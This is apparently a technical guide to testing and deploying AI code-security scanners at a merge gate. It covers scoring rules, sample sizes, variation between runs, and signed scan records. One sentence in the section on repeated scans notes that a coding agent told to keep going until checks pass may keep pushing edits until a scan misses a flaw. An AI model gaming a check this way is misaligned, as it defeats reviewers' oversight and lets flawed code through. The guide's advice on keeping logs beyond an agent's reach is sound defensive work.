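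In a test, the scanner should have access to exactly what it would have had at the gate on the day of the change. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026) describes pilot runs in which some agents went online and found published reports of the flaws they were supposed to discover. *VEX-Bench* (2026) runs its agents in isolated containers and removes the version history, which could contain the fix. If the scanner normally reads the history, however, removing all of it changes the configuration being tested, so it is better to remove only what comes after the change under test.

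The test also has to use the production prompt. Neef and colleagues found that models generally did better when the prompt named the type of flaw to look for, so a test prompt that names SQL injection makes the task easier than a gate prompt that requests a security review. Once a team has used a case to improve the prompt, it can't use that case to measure the improvement. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri had too few cases to set any aside, so they allowed themselves only one round of tuning.

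A scan that crashes, times out or refuses the task counts as a miss. Pellew and Raza score scans this way, and under this rule Claude Opus 4.6 lost its place above Sonnet 4.6 because Opus finished only 19 of the 26 projects.

### What counts as finding a flaw

Suppose a label marks an SQL injection at line 212 of the payments search page, and the scanner reports an SQL injection at line 40 of a different file. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) would count this as a success because it credits the right type of flaw anywhere in the project. Pellew and Raza would count it as both a miss and a false alarm, because they require the right file, an accepted type and a location within ten lines of the label.

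The choice of scoring rule can change a score enormously. The table shows the same output scored under two rules. The upper two rows come from Ji and colleagues' hardest cases, where agents were told where an attacker's input enters and had to locate a dangerous operation. The lower two come from Chen and colleagues' test of CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer.

| Scanner and cases | Score under the looser rule | Score under the stricter rule |
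|---|---|---|
| MiniSWE with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Right file: 51% | Within five lines: 16% |
| Claude Code with GLM-5.2 | Right file: 49% | Within five lines: 30% |
| CodeRabbit, 31 flawed pull requests | Blocks the merge: 77% | Names the right flaw: 52% |
| CodeRabbit, the 14 with something missing | Blocks the merge: 64% | Names the right flaw: 21% |

Blocking a flawed change for the wrong reason does little good. In one of Chen and colleagues' cases, a pull request let users supply the ID of a run without checking that it belonged to their project, so they could reach other projects' data. A reviewer blocked it because of how the page displayed secrets. The pull request's author could have fixed the display, pushed again and merged the change with the ownership check still missing.

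For a gate that blocks changes based on a scanner's findings, a sensible rule is to check whether fixing what the scanner reported would remove the flaw. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri have a language model apply this rule, which suits missing checks because they could correctly be reported at several places in the code. But the model can be wrong, and they used GPT-5.5, one of the models under test, without a large-scale comparison against human judgments. Chen and colleagues use two model graders, hide from them which system wrote the review, and have people settle the disagreements and spot-check the agreements. A looser rule is defensible for a gate that approves changes with clean results, because any alarm sends the change to a person, but it assumes that the person will look beyond the finding that raised the alarm.

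Partial credit can help when a scanner reports a vulnerability type closely related to the correct one. *Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection* (2026), for example, accepts one kind of buffer overflow for another. The team should choose its scoring rule before seeing any results and report it next to the score.

Findings that match no label need separate treatment, because a test set rarely lists every flaw in the code. On the repositories where Sonnet 4.6 missed the labeled flaw, it reported five other problems on average. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri think these could be genuine, so they don't calculate precision. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) instead counts a warning as false if it involves a file with a known flaw but doesn't match that flaw. This makes precision too low when the scanner correctly reports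 a second flaw in the file. The safest approach is to have a person check each unmatched finding.

### How many cases the test needs

A scanner that finds 48 of 60 flaws has a measured recall of 80%, but its true recall could easily be higher or lower. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range. For a measured share $\hat p$ of $n$ cases, it runs between

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

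where $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. For 48 of 60, the range is about 68% to 88%. The example claim promises at least 80% with 95% confidence, so this result doesn't support it, even though the measured figure is exactly 80%. The scanner would have to find 55 of the 60, for a range of 82% to 96%. A scanner that finds 85% needs about 250 cases to put the bottom of its range above 80%. Each flaw type in the claim needs its own set of that size.

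Small tests establish little because these ranges are so wide. GPT-5.5's score of 21 out of 40 at Airbnb is consistent with a true recall of 38% to 67%, and its lead over Sonnet 4.6 on the same pull requests could be due to chance.

If a clean scan is the only approval a change needs, the team may want to show that the scanner misses fewer than 5% of flaws. A scanner that misses exactly 5% would find the flaws in all $n$ test cases with probability $0.95^n$, which first falls below 5% at 59 cases (4.8%). The team therefore needs 59 cases with no misses, or 93 with at most one.

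The calculation assumes that each case is drawn independently from the flaws the scanner will encounter. Sixty copies of the same mistake in sixty endpoints therefore provide little more information than one case. The interval also accounts only for sampling error. If the planted flaws are too easy to find, adding more of them will narrow the interval around the wrong value.

### How many alarms are real

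Precision depends on how common flaws are. Suppose 2% of 1,000 changes contain a flaw, and the scanner has 80% recall and flags 5% of the sound changes.

| | Alarm | Clean result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed changes | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Sound changes | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 65 alarms are real, or 24.6%, just short of the quarter stated in the example claim. Of the 935 clean results, 99.6% are right, but 98% of all the changes were sound to begin with, and the scanner still misses four of the 20 flaws.

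In a test where half the cases are flawed, 94% of the same scanner's alarms will be real. Published precision figures often come from code with many flaws like this. Pellew and Raza's benchmark consists of teaching applications with 676 flaws in about 20,000 lines, or one every 30 lines. Sonnet 4.6's 78.5% precision on that benchmark does not indicate what developers would see on ordinary changes.

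The false-alarm rate on sound changes applies better to real use, if the test contains enough of them and they resemble real work. PRGuard, running on DeepSeek, wrongly blocked 4 of Chen and colleagues' 50 clean pull requests, which puts its false-alarm rate between 3% and 19%. With 80% recall and 2% of changes flawed, precision could be anywhere from 8% to 34%. Those 50 are repaired versions of flawed changes, so they probably look more suspicious than everyday code. Pellew and Raza include 120 deliberate traps, such as a database call that looks open to injection but is made safe by the library. These cases help show whether a scanner interprets the code correctly, but a team should leave them out of its estimate of everyday false alarms.

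A team can also run the scanner on real changes without letting it block anything, and have people check every alarm. This measures precision directly. Measuring recall takes much more work, because the missed flaws are hidden among the changes the scanner didn't flag. If experts reread 100 of the 935 unflagged changes in the example, there is an almost two-in-three chance that they would find none of the four missed flaws.

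### What a single score hides

Benchmarks often combine recall and precision into one score, and the formula can determine which scanner ranks first. Pellew and Raza sell one of the scanners they tested, Kolega.Dev. It found 81% of the flaws with 39% precision, while Sonnet 4.6 found 50% with 79% precision. Under their preferred score, which gives recall nine times the weight of precision, Kolega.Dev leads Sonnet 4.6 by 73 to 52. With equal weights, Sonnet 4.6 leads by 61 to 52 and Kolega.Dev comes sixth. Pellew and Raza publish both rankings and all their data, so readers can choose. A team that has estimated its losses from an escape and from a wrongful hold can use those estimates instead of a benchmark's weights.

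An average detection rate can hide a type of flaw that a model never finds. Neef and colleagues tested six models on four WordPress plugins with one known flaw each. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best detection rate, at 63%. It found the flaws in three of the plugins 84% of the time but never found the one in the fourth. That flaw let an attacker store a script that would run in visitors' browsers, and no model found it in any of 90 attempts. A team that relied on the 63% figure would expect a second or third scan to catch what the first one missed, but repeating the scan would not help with this flaw.

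A scanner's failure to detect a flaw type is easier to overlook when the test set contains few cases of it. If three of 60 cases are of one type, a scanner that misses all three can still score 95%. Three misses out of three don't prove that the scanner can't detect that type, since they are compatible with a recall of up to 56%, but they are a good reason to collect more cases of it.

Some blind spots recur across models. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri list four kinds of flaw that all three of their models consistently missed:

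- errors in business logic, and requests that exhaust the system's resources
- outside packages with known vulnerabilities
- responses that expose a field the company treats as internal
- user input that passes through several services before it does harm

The code doesn't show whether a field is internal, so a better model alone may not help. Current agents also handle some kinds of flaws better than others. The best score in Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues' benchmark is 80% for flaws in cryptography and the handling of secrets, 60% for authentication flaws, and 58% for flaws in how a program decides which requests to trust.

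### When a second scanner helps

Running a rule-based scanner alongside the AI scanner helps only if it catches flaws that the AI scanner misses. Suppose the AI scanner finds 48 of 60 flaws (80% recall) and the rules find 30 (50%). If all 30 are among the 48, combined recall stays at 80%. If the rules catch half of the 12 flaws the AI scanner missed, combined recall rises to 90%, and if they catch all 12, it reaches 100%. The rules' own recall doesn't show which case applies, so the number to report is how many of the AI scanner's misses the rules catch, for each flaw type.

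The evidence is mixed on whether conventional rule-based tools catch flaws that AI reviewers miss. Three times, GPT-5.5 read a file containing a well-known unsafe call for loading data and reported nothing. A simple rule that looks for that call would catch it every time. A conventional tool can also find vulnerable outside packages by looking up their version numbers in a database. But on 21 of Chen and colleagues' pull requests to which CodeQL's security rules applied, CodeQL identified none of the target flaws, so it would have added nothing to any AI reviewer there. In Pellew and Raza's tests, general-purpose models found 95% of SQL injections and rule-based tools found 32%, so the rules could add at most five percentage points for that type.

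A second AI scanner can help too. In Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues' benchmark, the best agent solved 198 of the 250 tasks at least once in four attempts per task, and the top three together solved 226 in twelve. Extra attempts help even with a single agent, so only part of the gain comes from the agents failing on different tasks.

A second scanner also adds false alarms. In the example of 1,000 changes, suppose its rules raise recall to 90% and wrongly flag another 49 changes. The gate then stops 18 flaws instead of 16, and developers face 116 alarms instead of 65. If a missed flaw costs 20,000 and a false alarm costs 200, catching two more flaws saves 40,000, while the extra false alarms cost 9,800. But if each false alarm costs 1,200 because it also teaches developers to dismiss real findings, the extra 49 cost 58,800, and the team would do better to let the rules comment on changes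 without blocking them.

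## Measuring how results vary between identical runs

A test that runs each case once shows whether the scanner found a flaw, but not how often it would find that flaw again. If the scanner finds one flaw in 19 of 20 scans and another in 4 of 20, a single scan can still find both, but the scanner will usually miss the second at the merge gate. To tell them apart, a team has to repeat its test scans and count how many find each flaw.

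### Why identical scans differ

A language model produces its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, scoring every token in its vocabulary at each step. The software around it turns the scores into probabilities and usually picks a token at random in proportion to them. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example in which an agent's most likely next action has a probability of 64%, so the agent does something else in more than a third of runs. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favors high scores. In the example, halving the temperature raises the most likely action's probability to 87%. At temperature zero, the software always picks the top-scoring token.

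Temperature zero removes the random draw, but results still vary because the scores can change. Computers round their arithmetic results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different sum. In an extreme case from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Providers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. Batch size depends on how busy the servers are, so two identical scans an hour apart can get slightly different scores. The lab also repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got the same answer every time, which is evidence against many engineers' earlier explanation that results vary because parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order.

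A tiny change in token scores can change the output only when the top two tokens nearly tie. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran the same inputs through a small model alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), always among the 4.3% of steps with the closest top two scores. A scan can run to thousands of tokens, and if each step has an independent 0.19% chance of changing, about 85% of 1,000-token outputs will contain at least one change. The variation also appeared and disappeared as input length changed. It was absent at 512 tokens but present at 384 with smaller batches, so a team that checks repeatability on one short file may wrongly conclude that its scanner is deterministic.

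Providers can remove this source of variation, but doing so lowers throughput. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab got identical outputs in 1,000 runs by fixing the order of the additions, which cut throughput by about 61.5%. The team behind SGLang, a program for serving models, later reduced the loss to about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes limiting the loss by enforcing determinism only for the requests that need it. A team that hosts its own model can choose one of these methods, but customers of a hosted model usually have to take what the provider offers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that thousands of requests to OpenAI's service still produced occasional differences with fixed random seeds. Some models don't accept a temperature of zero. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7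 and Opus 5 return an error if a request changes the temperature from its default, and Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) warn that Claude Haiku 5.5 can do the same.

If the scanner is an agent that chooses what to read, small differences between runs can grow. One changed token can lead it to open the database code instead of the permissions code, and everything it reads afterward may then differ. A timeout or a failed search can have the same effect. Logging which files each run opened is useful because a flaw in a file the agent never opened needs a different remedy from a flaw in code it read and dismissed. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, suggest comparing the variation in an agent's sequence of actions over repeated runs on one target with the variation across different targets.

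Even a deterministic AI scanner could give a different answer after someone renames a variable. Reproducing a result doesn't make it more likely to be right, though auditors may still want reproducible results.

### How much the findings vary

Three studies from 2026 measured the variation by repeating identical scans.

| Study | Code | Models | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tal and colleagues, June | Ten small JavaScript projects | Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 134 of 158 findings that matched a reference set appeared in every run, but 80 of 161 others appeared in only one |
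| Neef and colleagues, June | Four WordPress plugins | Six, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | Depending on the model, 50% to 95% of tasks had the same outcome in every run |
| Wu and colleagues, September | Pillow, an image library for Python | GPT-5 mini | 10 | 125 to 147 findings per run, 243 in total, 56 in every run |

Tal and colleagues work for Snyk, and their reference set is the 44 findings reported by Snyk's own rule-based scanner. That scanner therefore scores 100% by definition, and a finding outside the set isn't necessarily false. Agreement between runs doesn't show whether a finding is real either. On one project, all 25 model runs reported an SQL injection that Snyk's scanner had missed, and the researchers accept that it is probably real. On another, all 25 runs falsely reported an SQL injection in a function that printed the query without sending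 it to a database.

The gap between 85% of matched findings and 50% of unmatched ones also comes partly from how the study counts findings. A finding matches a reference finding if the type of flaw is the same, but two unmatched findings count as the same only if the file and line agree. If a model reports the same unmatched problem at line 40 in one run and line 42 in the next, the study counts two findings. The models also differed greatly. At medium effort, Opus 4.6 produced five unmatched findings, all of which recurred, while Sonnet 4.6 produced 60, of which 37 appeared only once.

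In the Pillow test, Wu and colleagues used fixed rules, instead of the agent, to choose where to look. The rules selected 8,115 places in the code, and the model judged the same places in each of ten runs. It gave the same verdict every time on 93% of them, but for most of those it found nothing wrong. It flagged 243 places at least once, and fewer than a quarter of those in every run. Nearly all the variation came from changed verdicts, and none came from crashes.

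Totals can hide this variation. The number of findings on Pillow stayed within a fairly narrow range while the findings themselves changed. In the test by Neef and colleagues, the open model Qwen 3.5 detected the known flaw in exactly 35% of tasks in each of the three runs, but it had the same outcome every time on only half of the tasks. A consistent scanner isn't necessarily a good one, because it can miss the same flaws every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model, at 95%, but detected the flaw only 48% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the best detection rate, was only 75% consistent.

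None of the models in these repeated tests is current. Since September, Anthropic alone has released Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2. Newer models may give more consistent results between runs, but a team needs to measure the variation in its own configuration.

### Stable and unstable misses

A miss is unstable if the scanner overlooks a flaw in some runs but finds it in others, and stable if it overlooks the flaw in every run. Repeating the scan helps only with unstable misses.

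Pillow provides examples of both. The version that Wu and colleagues scanned contained 21 vulnerabilities that later became public. Only five reached the model. The ten runs together reported four of these, but a typical run reported just one. More runs would not have found the other sixteen, which dropped out before reaching the model. Eight of those dropped out because the harness had no rule for that type of flaw.

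A model can also read the flawed code and misjudge it every time. This happened with the WordPress flaw that no model found in the test by Neef and colleagues. According to the logs, the models that examined the code saw a function that makes user input safe to display and concluded that there was no problem. But the plugin edits the text afterward, which reopens the vulnerability. A model with a better prompt, or a person who knows the plugin, might catch this.

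A few misses don't prove that a scanner will always miss a flaw. A scanner that finds a flaw 45% of the time will miss it in five straight runs about one time in 20. After ten misses in a row, the true detection rate could still be as high as 26%.

### What repetition adds

Suppose a scanner finds half of the flaws 95% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. A single run finds 57.5% on average. It is tempting to calculate that three runs would miss only 0.425³ of the flaws, or 8%, and so find 92%. But that treats every flaw as equally hard to find. If the scanner finds flaw $i$ with probability $p_i$ in each run, and the runs are independent for any given flaw, the expected recall of $n$ runs together is

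$$R_n = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^n\right],$$

where $N$ is the number of flaws. Three runs find almost all of the easy half and 48.8% of the hard half, or 74% overall.

| Runs | Recall of all runs together | Recall if every flaw were equally hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5% | 57.5% |
| 2 | 68% | 82% |
| 3 | 74% | 92% |
| 5 | 84% | 99% |
| 10 | 95% | Almost 100% |

The simple calculation is too optimistic whenever some flaws are harder to find than others, because later runs mostly find the easy flaws again. If a tenth of the flaws are stable misses, which the scanner never finds, no number of runs can raise recall above 90%.

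The findings on Pillow follow a similar curve. One run reported about 55% of the findings from all ten runs combined. If each finding had been equally likely to appear, three runs would have covered 91% of the total and five runs 98%. They actually covered 76% and 86%. Wu and colleagues estimate from the number of rare findings that this harness could report about 302 places if they kept repeating the scan. They did not confirm the findings, so the curve shows how quickly reports accumulate, whether or not they are real flaws.

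Several runs of a cheap model can be better value than one run of an expensive one. Each GPT-5 mini run on Pillow cost about $161, compared with $900 for GPT-5.5. One run of the smaller model covered 78% of what GPT-5.5 reported, and ten runs together covered at least 97%. However, this harness limits the model to narrow questions about one place at a time, and a small model may do worse if it has to explore a whole project.

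### Any alarm, a majority vote or a confirming test

A team that scans each change several times needs a rule for combining the results. The gate can block the change if any scan reports a flaw, or only if most of them do. It can also require confirmation, such as a working exploit or a test that fails because of the flaw.

To compare these rules, suppose 20 of 1,000 changes contain a flaw. Each scan has a 95% chance of finding any flaw in one half of these and a 20% chance for the other half. Of the 980 sound changes, 20 look unsafe and set off an alarm in 95% of scans, and another 300 set one off in 10% of scans. Scanning every change once therefore wrongly flags an average of 49 sound changes, the same 5% as in the earlier examples. A scan costs 1 and a confirming test costs 10. The test confirms 80% of real flaws and wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms. As before, an escape costs 20,000,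 and a false alarm costs 200, or 1,200 if it teaches developers to dismiss real findings.

| Rule for blocking | Flaws caught | False alarms | Total cost if a false alarm costs 200 | Total cost if a false alarm costs 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm in a single scan | 11.5 | 49 | 181,000 | 230,000 |
| Any alarm in three scans | 14.9 | 101 | 126,000 | 227,000 |
| Alarms in at least two of three scans | 11.0 | 28 | 189,000 | 218,000 |
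| Any alarm in three scans, then a confirming test | 11.9 | 5 | 167,000 | 172,000 |

Blocking on any alarm costs the least when false alarms are inexpensive. When they are expensive, confirming alarms first costs less. A majority vote is not the best choice in either case, because it costs three times as much to run as a single scan and catches slightly fewer flaws. It catches fewer because voting makes the scanner more likely to report the flaws it usually finds but less likely to report the rest.

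Voting can look much better on a benchmark. On the JavaScript projects, requiring three out of five runs to agree would discard 104 of the 161 unmatched findings and keep at least 134 of the 158 matched ones. On Pillow, the same rule would probably discard most of the known vulnerabilities that the model found, because a typical run reported only one of them. Voting is a reasonable way to cut noise if the team has checked that its scanner finds the important flaws in most runs.

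A vote also does little to reduce recurring false alarms. Noumi and colleagues analyze tools that judge whether an attack on an AI system succeeded, and show that a second check multiplies the evidence of the first only if the two make different mistakes. The same applies to scans. In the example, one alarm multiplies the odds of a flaw by 11.5. If a second scan's mistakes were independent of the first's, a second alarm would multiply the odds by 11.5 again, and 73% of changes with two alarms would contain a flaw. But the scanner keeps flagging the same harmless code, so the second alarm multiplies the odds by only 1.9, and the share is 31%.

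A test that runs the program can break this pattern because it doesn't depend on the model's judgment. For the false SQL injection that appeared in 25 out of 25 runs, sending a malicious search term would have shown that there was no database to attack. For a missing permission check, the test can log in as one user and request another user's record.

Confirmation can also miss real flaws, because some are hard to trigger in a test environment. Wu and colleagues examined 2,125 findings from 14 other projects at this stage. They obtained evidence from the running program for 644, rejected 1,099, and could not resolve the other 382. A failed exploit is weak evidence that code is safe, so it makes sense to block on confirmed findings and send the unresolved ones to a reviewer.

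The gate also needs a rule for repeated scans of the same change. If only the latest result counts, a flaw that the scanner reports 80% of the time has a 49% chance of being missed at least once in three scans. An author can get those extra scans by pushing small edits, and a coding agent told to keep going until the checks pass may do so without anyone intending to evade the gate. Cloudflare's reviewer reduces this risk by starting each new run from the earlier findings. It is safer still to keep a finding open until a person or a test confirms that the flaw is gone.

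### Choosing the number of runs

A team can use its test set to decide how many scans each change should get:

1. Run every case ten times in the configuration that the gate uses. Start a new session for each run, because Wu and colleagues found that verdicts from one session tend to change together. Spread the runs over busy and quiet hours.
2. Treat two findings as the same if one fix would resolve both, even if the line numbers differ.
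3. Count how many runs found each flaw and how many raised an alarm on each clean change.
4. Estimate what a smaller number of scans would catch. If a flaw appeared in $c$ of $k$ test runs, the chance that at least one of $n$ runs chosen from them found it is

$$1-\binom{k-c}{n}\bigg/\binom{k}{n}.$$

5. Average this over all the flaws of a type, and do the same for the alarms on clean changes.
6. Calculate the total cost for each number of scans and each blocking rule, and choose the cheapest combination that meets the recall target and finishes in time.
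7. Look separately at every flaw that no run found. Decide whether a rule, a different prompt or a human reviewer will cover it.

For example, a flaw that appeared in two of ten test runs has a 53% chance of appearing in at least one of three. With the costs used above and a gate that blocks on any alarm, the total cost is lowest at 13 scans if a false alarm costs 200, and at two scans if it costs 1,200. Few teams would want to run 13 scans, and going from ten to 13 saves very little. Running the scans at the same time avoids most of the extra waiting, but the extra scans still cost money.

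Ten scans of each of 60 flaws produce 600 results, but these contain much less information than single scans of 600 different flaws. With the half-easy, half-hard mix, the standard error of average recall (the typical size of the sampling error) is 6.4 percentage points for one scan of each of 60 flaws, 5.0 for ten scans of each, and 2.0 for one scan of each of 600 flaws. The Wilson interval is therefore too narrow if a team enters 600 as the number of cases for the repeated scans. A better method is to draw many random samples of 60 flaws from the test set, allowing the same flaw to be drawn more than once and keeping its ten results together, and measure how much average recall varies between samples.

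The assurance claim should then describe the rule that the gate applies and the variation behind the headline figure. For SQL injection, the team could add:

Each change gets two scans in separate sessions, and the gate blocks it if either scan reports a high-severity finding. In ten test runs, single scans found between 47 and 53 of the 60 flaws. Two scans together found 55 on average, but every run missed the same three flaws.

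Stating the range stops people from reading too much into one result. If a scan of the same test set finds 53 flaws in January and 47 in February, the scanner may not have changed.

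## Recording what ran and protecting it from tampering

Test results apply only to the configuration that produced them. To rely on them at the merge gate, a team needs to record each scan in a form that a program can compare with the tested configuration.

### What to record

In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose a record format for coding agents and AI reviewers. They work for JFrog, which sells the kind of storage their design needs, and they don't report any use of the design. The fields below draw on their format and on the manifest that Lupo and colleagues kept for each of 80 runs of an AI code auditor.

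| Field | Why the team needs it |
|---|---|
| Commit scanned, and the commit it builds on | Together they determine the diff |
| Files supplied and files read | Show which code the scanner never saw |
| Requested model and actual model | Can differ after an outage |
| Provider route | Affects how the model runs and who receives the code |
| Harness version | "Latest" can mean something else an hour later |
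| Prompt | Sets what the model looks for and ignores |
| Effort and sampling settings | Each setting needs its own test results |
| Rules | Cover exclusions, severity thresholds and routing by file path |
| Tools and their versions | Determine what an agent can search or run |
| Completion status of each agent | Separates a clean result from a scan that stopped early |
| Start and finish times | Let the team match scans to outages and announced changes |
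| Raw output | Shows what the model reported before any filtering |

In Kainan and Hershman's format, both model fields are optional because a harness may be unable to identify which model answered. They should be mandatory for a scanner. A harness that can't identify the actual model should record "unknown" rather than copy the requested name.

The route matters because two hosts can run the same model differently. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a method for checking whether providers serve the model they advertise. The method has to allow for honest providers that set their own temperatures, cutoffs and default system prompts, usually without documenting them.

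The prompt can also vary within one harness version. At Cloudflare, for example, a review continues even if the harness fails to fetch a template. The record should therefore cover the prompt that the harness actually sent. Storing the fixed instructions separately from the text about the change, which differs in every prompt, lets a program compare the instructions across scans.

Completion status is easy to get wrong. *AI in the Pipeline* (Rao, 2025) includes a script that runs an AI review and reports success if the answer is empty or takes more than 30 seconds, discarding late answers even when they are complete. This is reasonable for Rao's advisory comments, which don't block the pipeline, but the same script used as a gate would pass code during an outage. Kainan and Hershman warn that GitHub accepts a skipped or neutral status for a required check, so a job that cannot confirm a complete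 scan has to report failure.

Cloudflare's harness retries a review if the model's output was cut off at the length limit. It also stops any specialist reviewer that produces no output for 60 seconds, and after 25 minutes it stops all that are still running. A single status for the whole review could hide the fact that the security specialist did not finish.

Keeping the model's raw output lets a team find out whether the model missed a flaw or a later filter dropped it. The team can also rescore old scans under a new rule without running another scan.

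### A record of a swapped model

Suppose configuration 14, from the example claim, uses a model called reviewer-5. On the morning of February 3, the provider has an outage and the harness falls back to reviewer-4, much as Cloudflare's harness falls back to older models. The team never tested reviewer-4. A pull request then adds a page to the accounts service that shows a customer's statements to anyone who supplies the customer's ID. The scan takes the usual three and a half minutes and returns no findings, and the check turns green. The record looks like this:

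```
commit:           4be19c7, based on 1d02f5a
files supplied:   6 of 7 (1 lock file removed)
files read:       9 (names in session log, sha256 51d8...0c3e)
requested model:  example/reviewer-5
actual model:     example/reviewer-4-20260301
provider route:   company gateway > example, EU region
harness:          3.8.1
prompt:           instructions sha256 a41f...77c2
                  change text sha256 e902...b15d
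effort:           high; default sampling
rules:            security-rules 22
tools:            read 1.4, search 2.0
status:           security agent completed; output not truncated
time:             2027-02-03 09:12:04 to 09:15:41 UTC
findings:         0
raw output:       sha256 7d20...f4a8

SHA-256 of the record above: c83d...19e6
```

The names and hashes are fictional, and the hashes are shortened. The only sign of a problem is that the requested and actual models differ. A clean result is not evidence that the scanner is working normally. In the earlier example of 1,000 changes, a fall in recall from 80% to 20% would raise the share of clean scans only from 93.5% to 94.7%.

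With this record, the gate can disregard the clean result because reviewer-4 isn't on the list of tested models. It can then hold the change until the provider recovers, or mark it as unscanned for the human reviewer. If the gate has already let changes through, the team can find and repeat every scan that used reviewer-4. At Cloudflare's average of about 180 runs an hour, a two-hour outage would affect up to 360 scans, which would cost about $430 to repeat. If the record didn't include the actual model, the team might later attribute the missed flaw to reviewer-5, which never scanned the code.

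The last line is a SHA-256 hash, a fixed-length value calculated from the record. Changing one character of the record gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make another record with the same hash. A stored hash therefore exposes later edits, unless the person editing the record can also replace the hash.

### Signing the record

A digital signature lets a reader check who signed a record and whether it has changed since. The signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can make the check. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is an open specification for showing how software was made. Its *Software attestations* defines an attestation as a signed, machine-readable statement about software. SLSA recommends a statement format from in-toto, a related project.

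An in-toto statement has a subject (the software it describes), a predicate type (the kind of statement) and a predicate (the content). For a scan, the subject would be the commit and the predicate would be the record above. Several systems can sign statements about one change:

| Signer | What the statement covers | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Code hosting service | Who changed the branch, when, and which checks it enforced | Merged commit |
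| Service that collects scan records | Configuration, completion status and output of the scan | Scanned commit |
| Build platform | Source code, build process and inputs | Finished program |

The service that collects scan records should run outside the scanner. Kainan and Hershman keep the log store and the signing key where the agent's tools can't access them, because a transcript the agent can rewrite is poor evidence of what the agent did.

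Matching these statements can be difficult because in-toto's *Statement layer specification* identifies subjects purely by hash. Teams often squash a pull request's commits into one when they merge it, which gives the merged commit a new hash that no scan record mentions. The collector can avoid this by also recording a hash of the files, which stays the same if no other changes have reached the main branch in the meantime. If other changes have, nobody has scanned the merged combination of files, and the gate should request a new scan.

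Before accepting a clean result, the gate can make these checks:

1. Get the commit's hash from the hosting service, and confirm that the statement is about that commit.
2. Check the signature, and confirm that the team authorized this signer to make this type of statement.
3. Fetch the session log and raw output, and recalculate their hashes.
4. Compare the recorded configuration with the tested one, and reject unknown or unexpected values.

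The gate should not count a scan if its statement is missing or fails any check. It must never treat a missing statement as a pass, because a signature exposes edits but can't stop someone from deleting the statement.

Teams that adapt SLSA's software build format for scans should change its rule on which parameters verifiers check. SLSA separates a build's external parameters, which its users supply and verifiers must check, from internal parameters, which the trusted build platform sets and verifiers may ignore. In the example, the harness chose reviewer-4, so the model would naturally be recorded as an internal parameter, and a verifier following the build rules would ignore the one value that revealed the problem. For scans, the gate should always check the model, route and prompt, whoever set them.

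### What a valid signature leaves open

Kainan and Hershman point out that a valid signature doesn't guarantee that the claims in a statement are true or complete. Their sample log records a session on April 8, 2026, with a model whose name includes the date July 1, 2026, and it gives a newly written file the hash of an empty file. These values are only illustrative, but a signature over them would still be valid. Gates should therefore also check that the claims are plausible, for example that the model existed at the time of the scan.

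Even a true and complete record is little evidence of how well a reviewer detects flaws. A signed copy of the record above would prove that reviewer-4 reported nothing on that commit, but only test results can show whether reviewer-4 can recognize a missing permission check. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) similarly warns against automatically treating signed provenance as proof that a system is safe or meets its requirements.

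The record's accuracy also depends on whoever supplies its contents. According to SLSA's *Build*, Build Level 3 protects provenance from outside attackers but not from a compromised build platform or a malicious insider at the platform. For a hosted scanner, the provider usually supplies the name of the model that actually ran, and the record cannot show whether that name is correct.

### Which changes void earlier test results

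Lupo and colleagues stop accepting earlier evidence when the model, route, repository, prompt or validator changes, so the verdict is inconclusive until there are new results. This is safe, but a team that adjusts its prompt every week would hardly ever have valid results. The team could instead base the amount of retesting on how each change might affect detection. The grading below is a matter of judgment.

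| Change | Earlier results | What to run |
|---|---|---|
| Different model, model version or fallback model | Void | Whole test set |
| Different effort or sampling setting | Void | Whole test set |
| Edited security instructions | Void | Whole test set |
| Harness change that affects which code the model sees or how it combines findings | Void | Whole test set |
| Same model through a different provider or host | Need a partial retest | Some cases of every flaw type and some clean changes; the whole set if results differ |
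| New rule or exclusion | Need a partial retest | Cases of the flaw types it affects, and clean changes |
| New version of a search tool | Need a partial retest | Cases in which the scanner used the tool |
| New repository, language or framework | Valid only for the old code | New cases from the new code |
| Stricter recall target, or a new severity threshold that the gate applies afterward | Valid | Nothing; recalculate from stored output |
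| New comment layout or dashboard | Valid | Nothing |

A prompt edit meant only to reduce noise still voids the test results, because it changes what the model is told to ignore. If the model field is "unknown", the scan belongs in the first row because the team has no test results to match it to.

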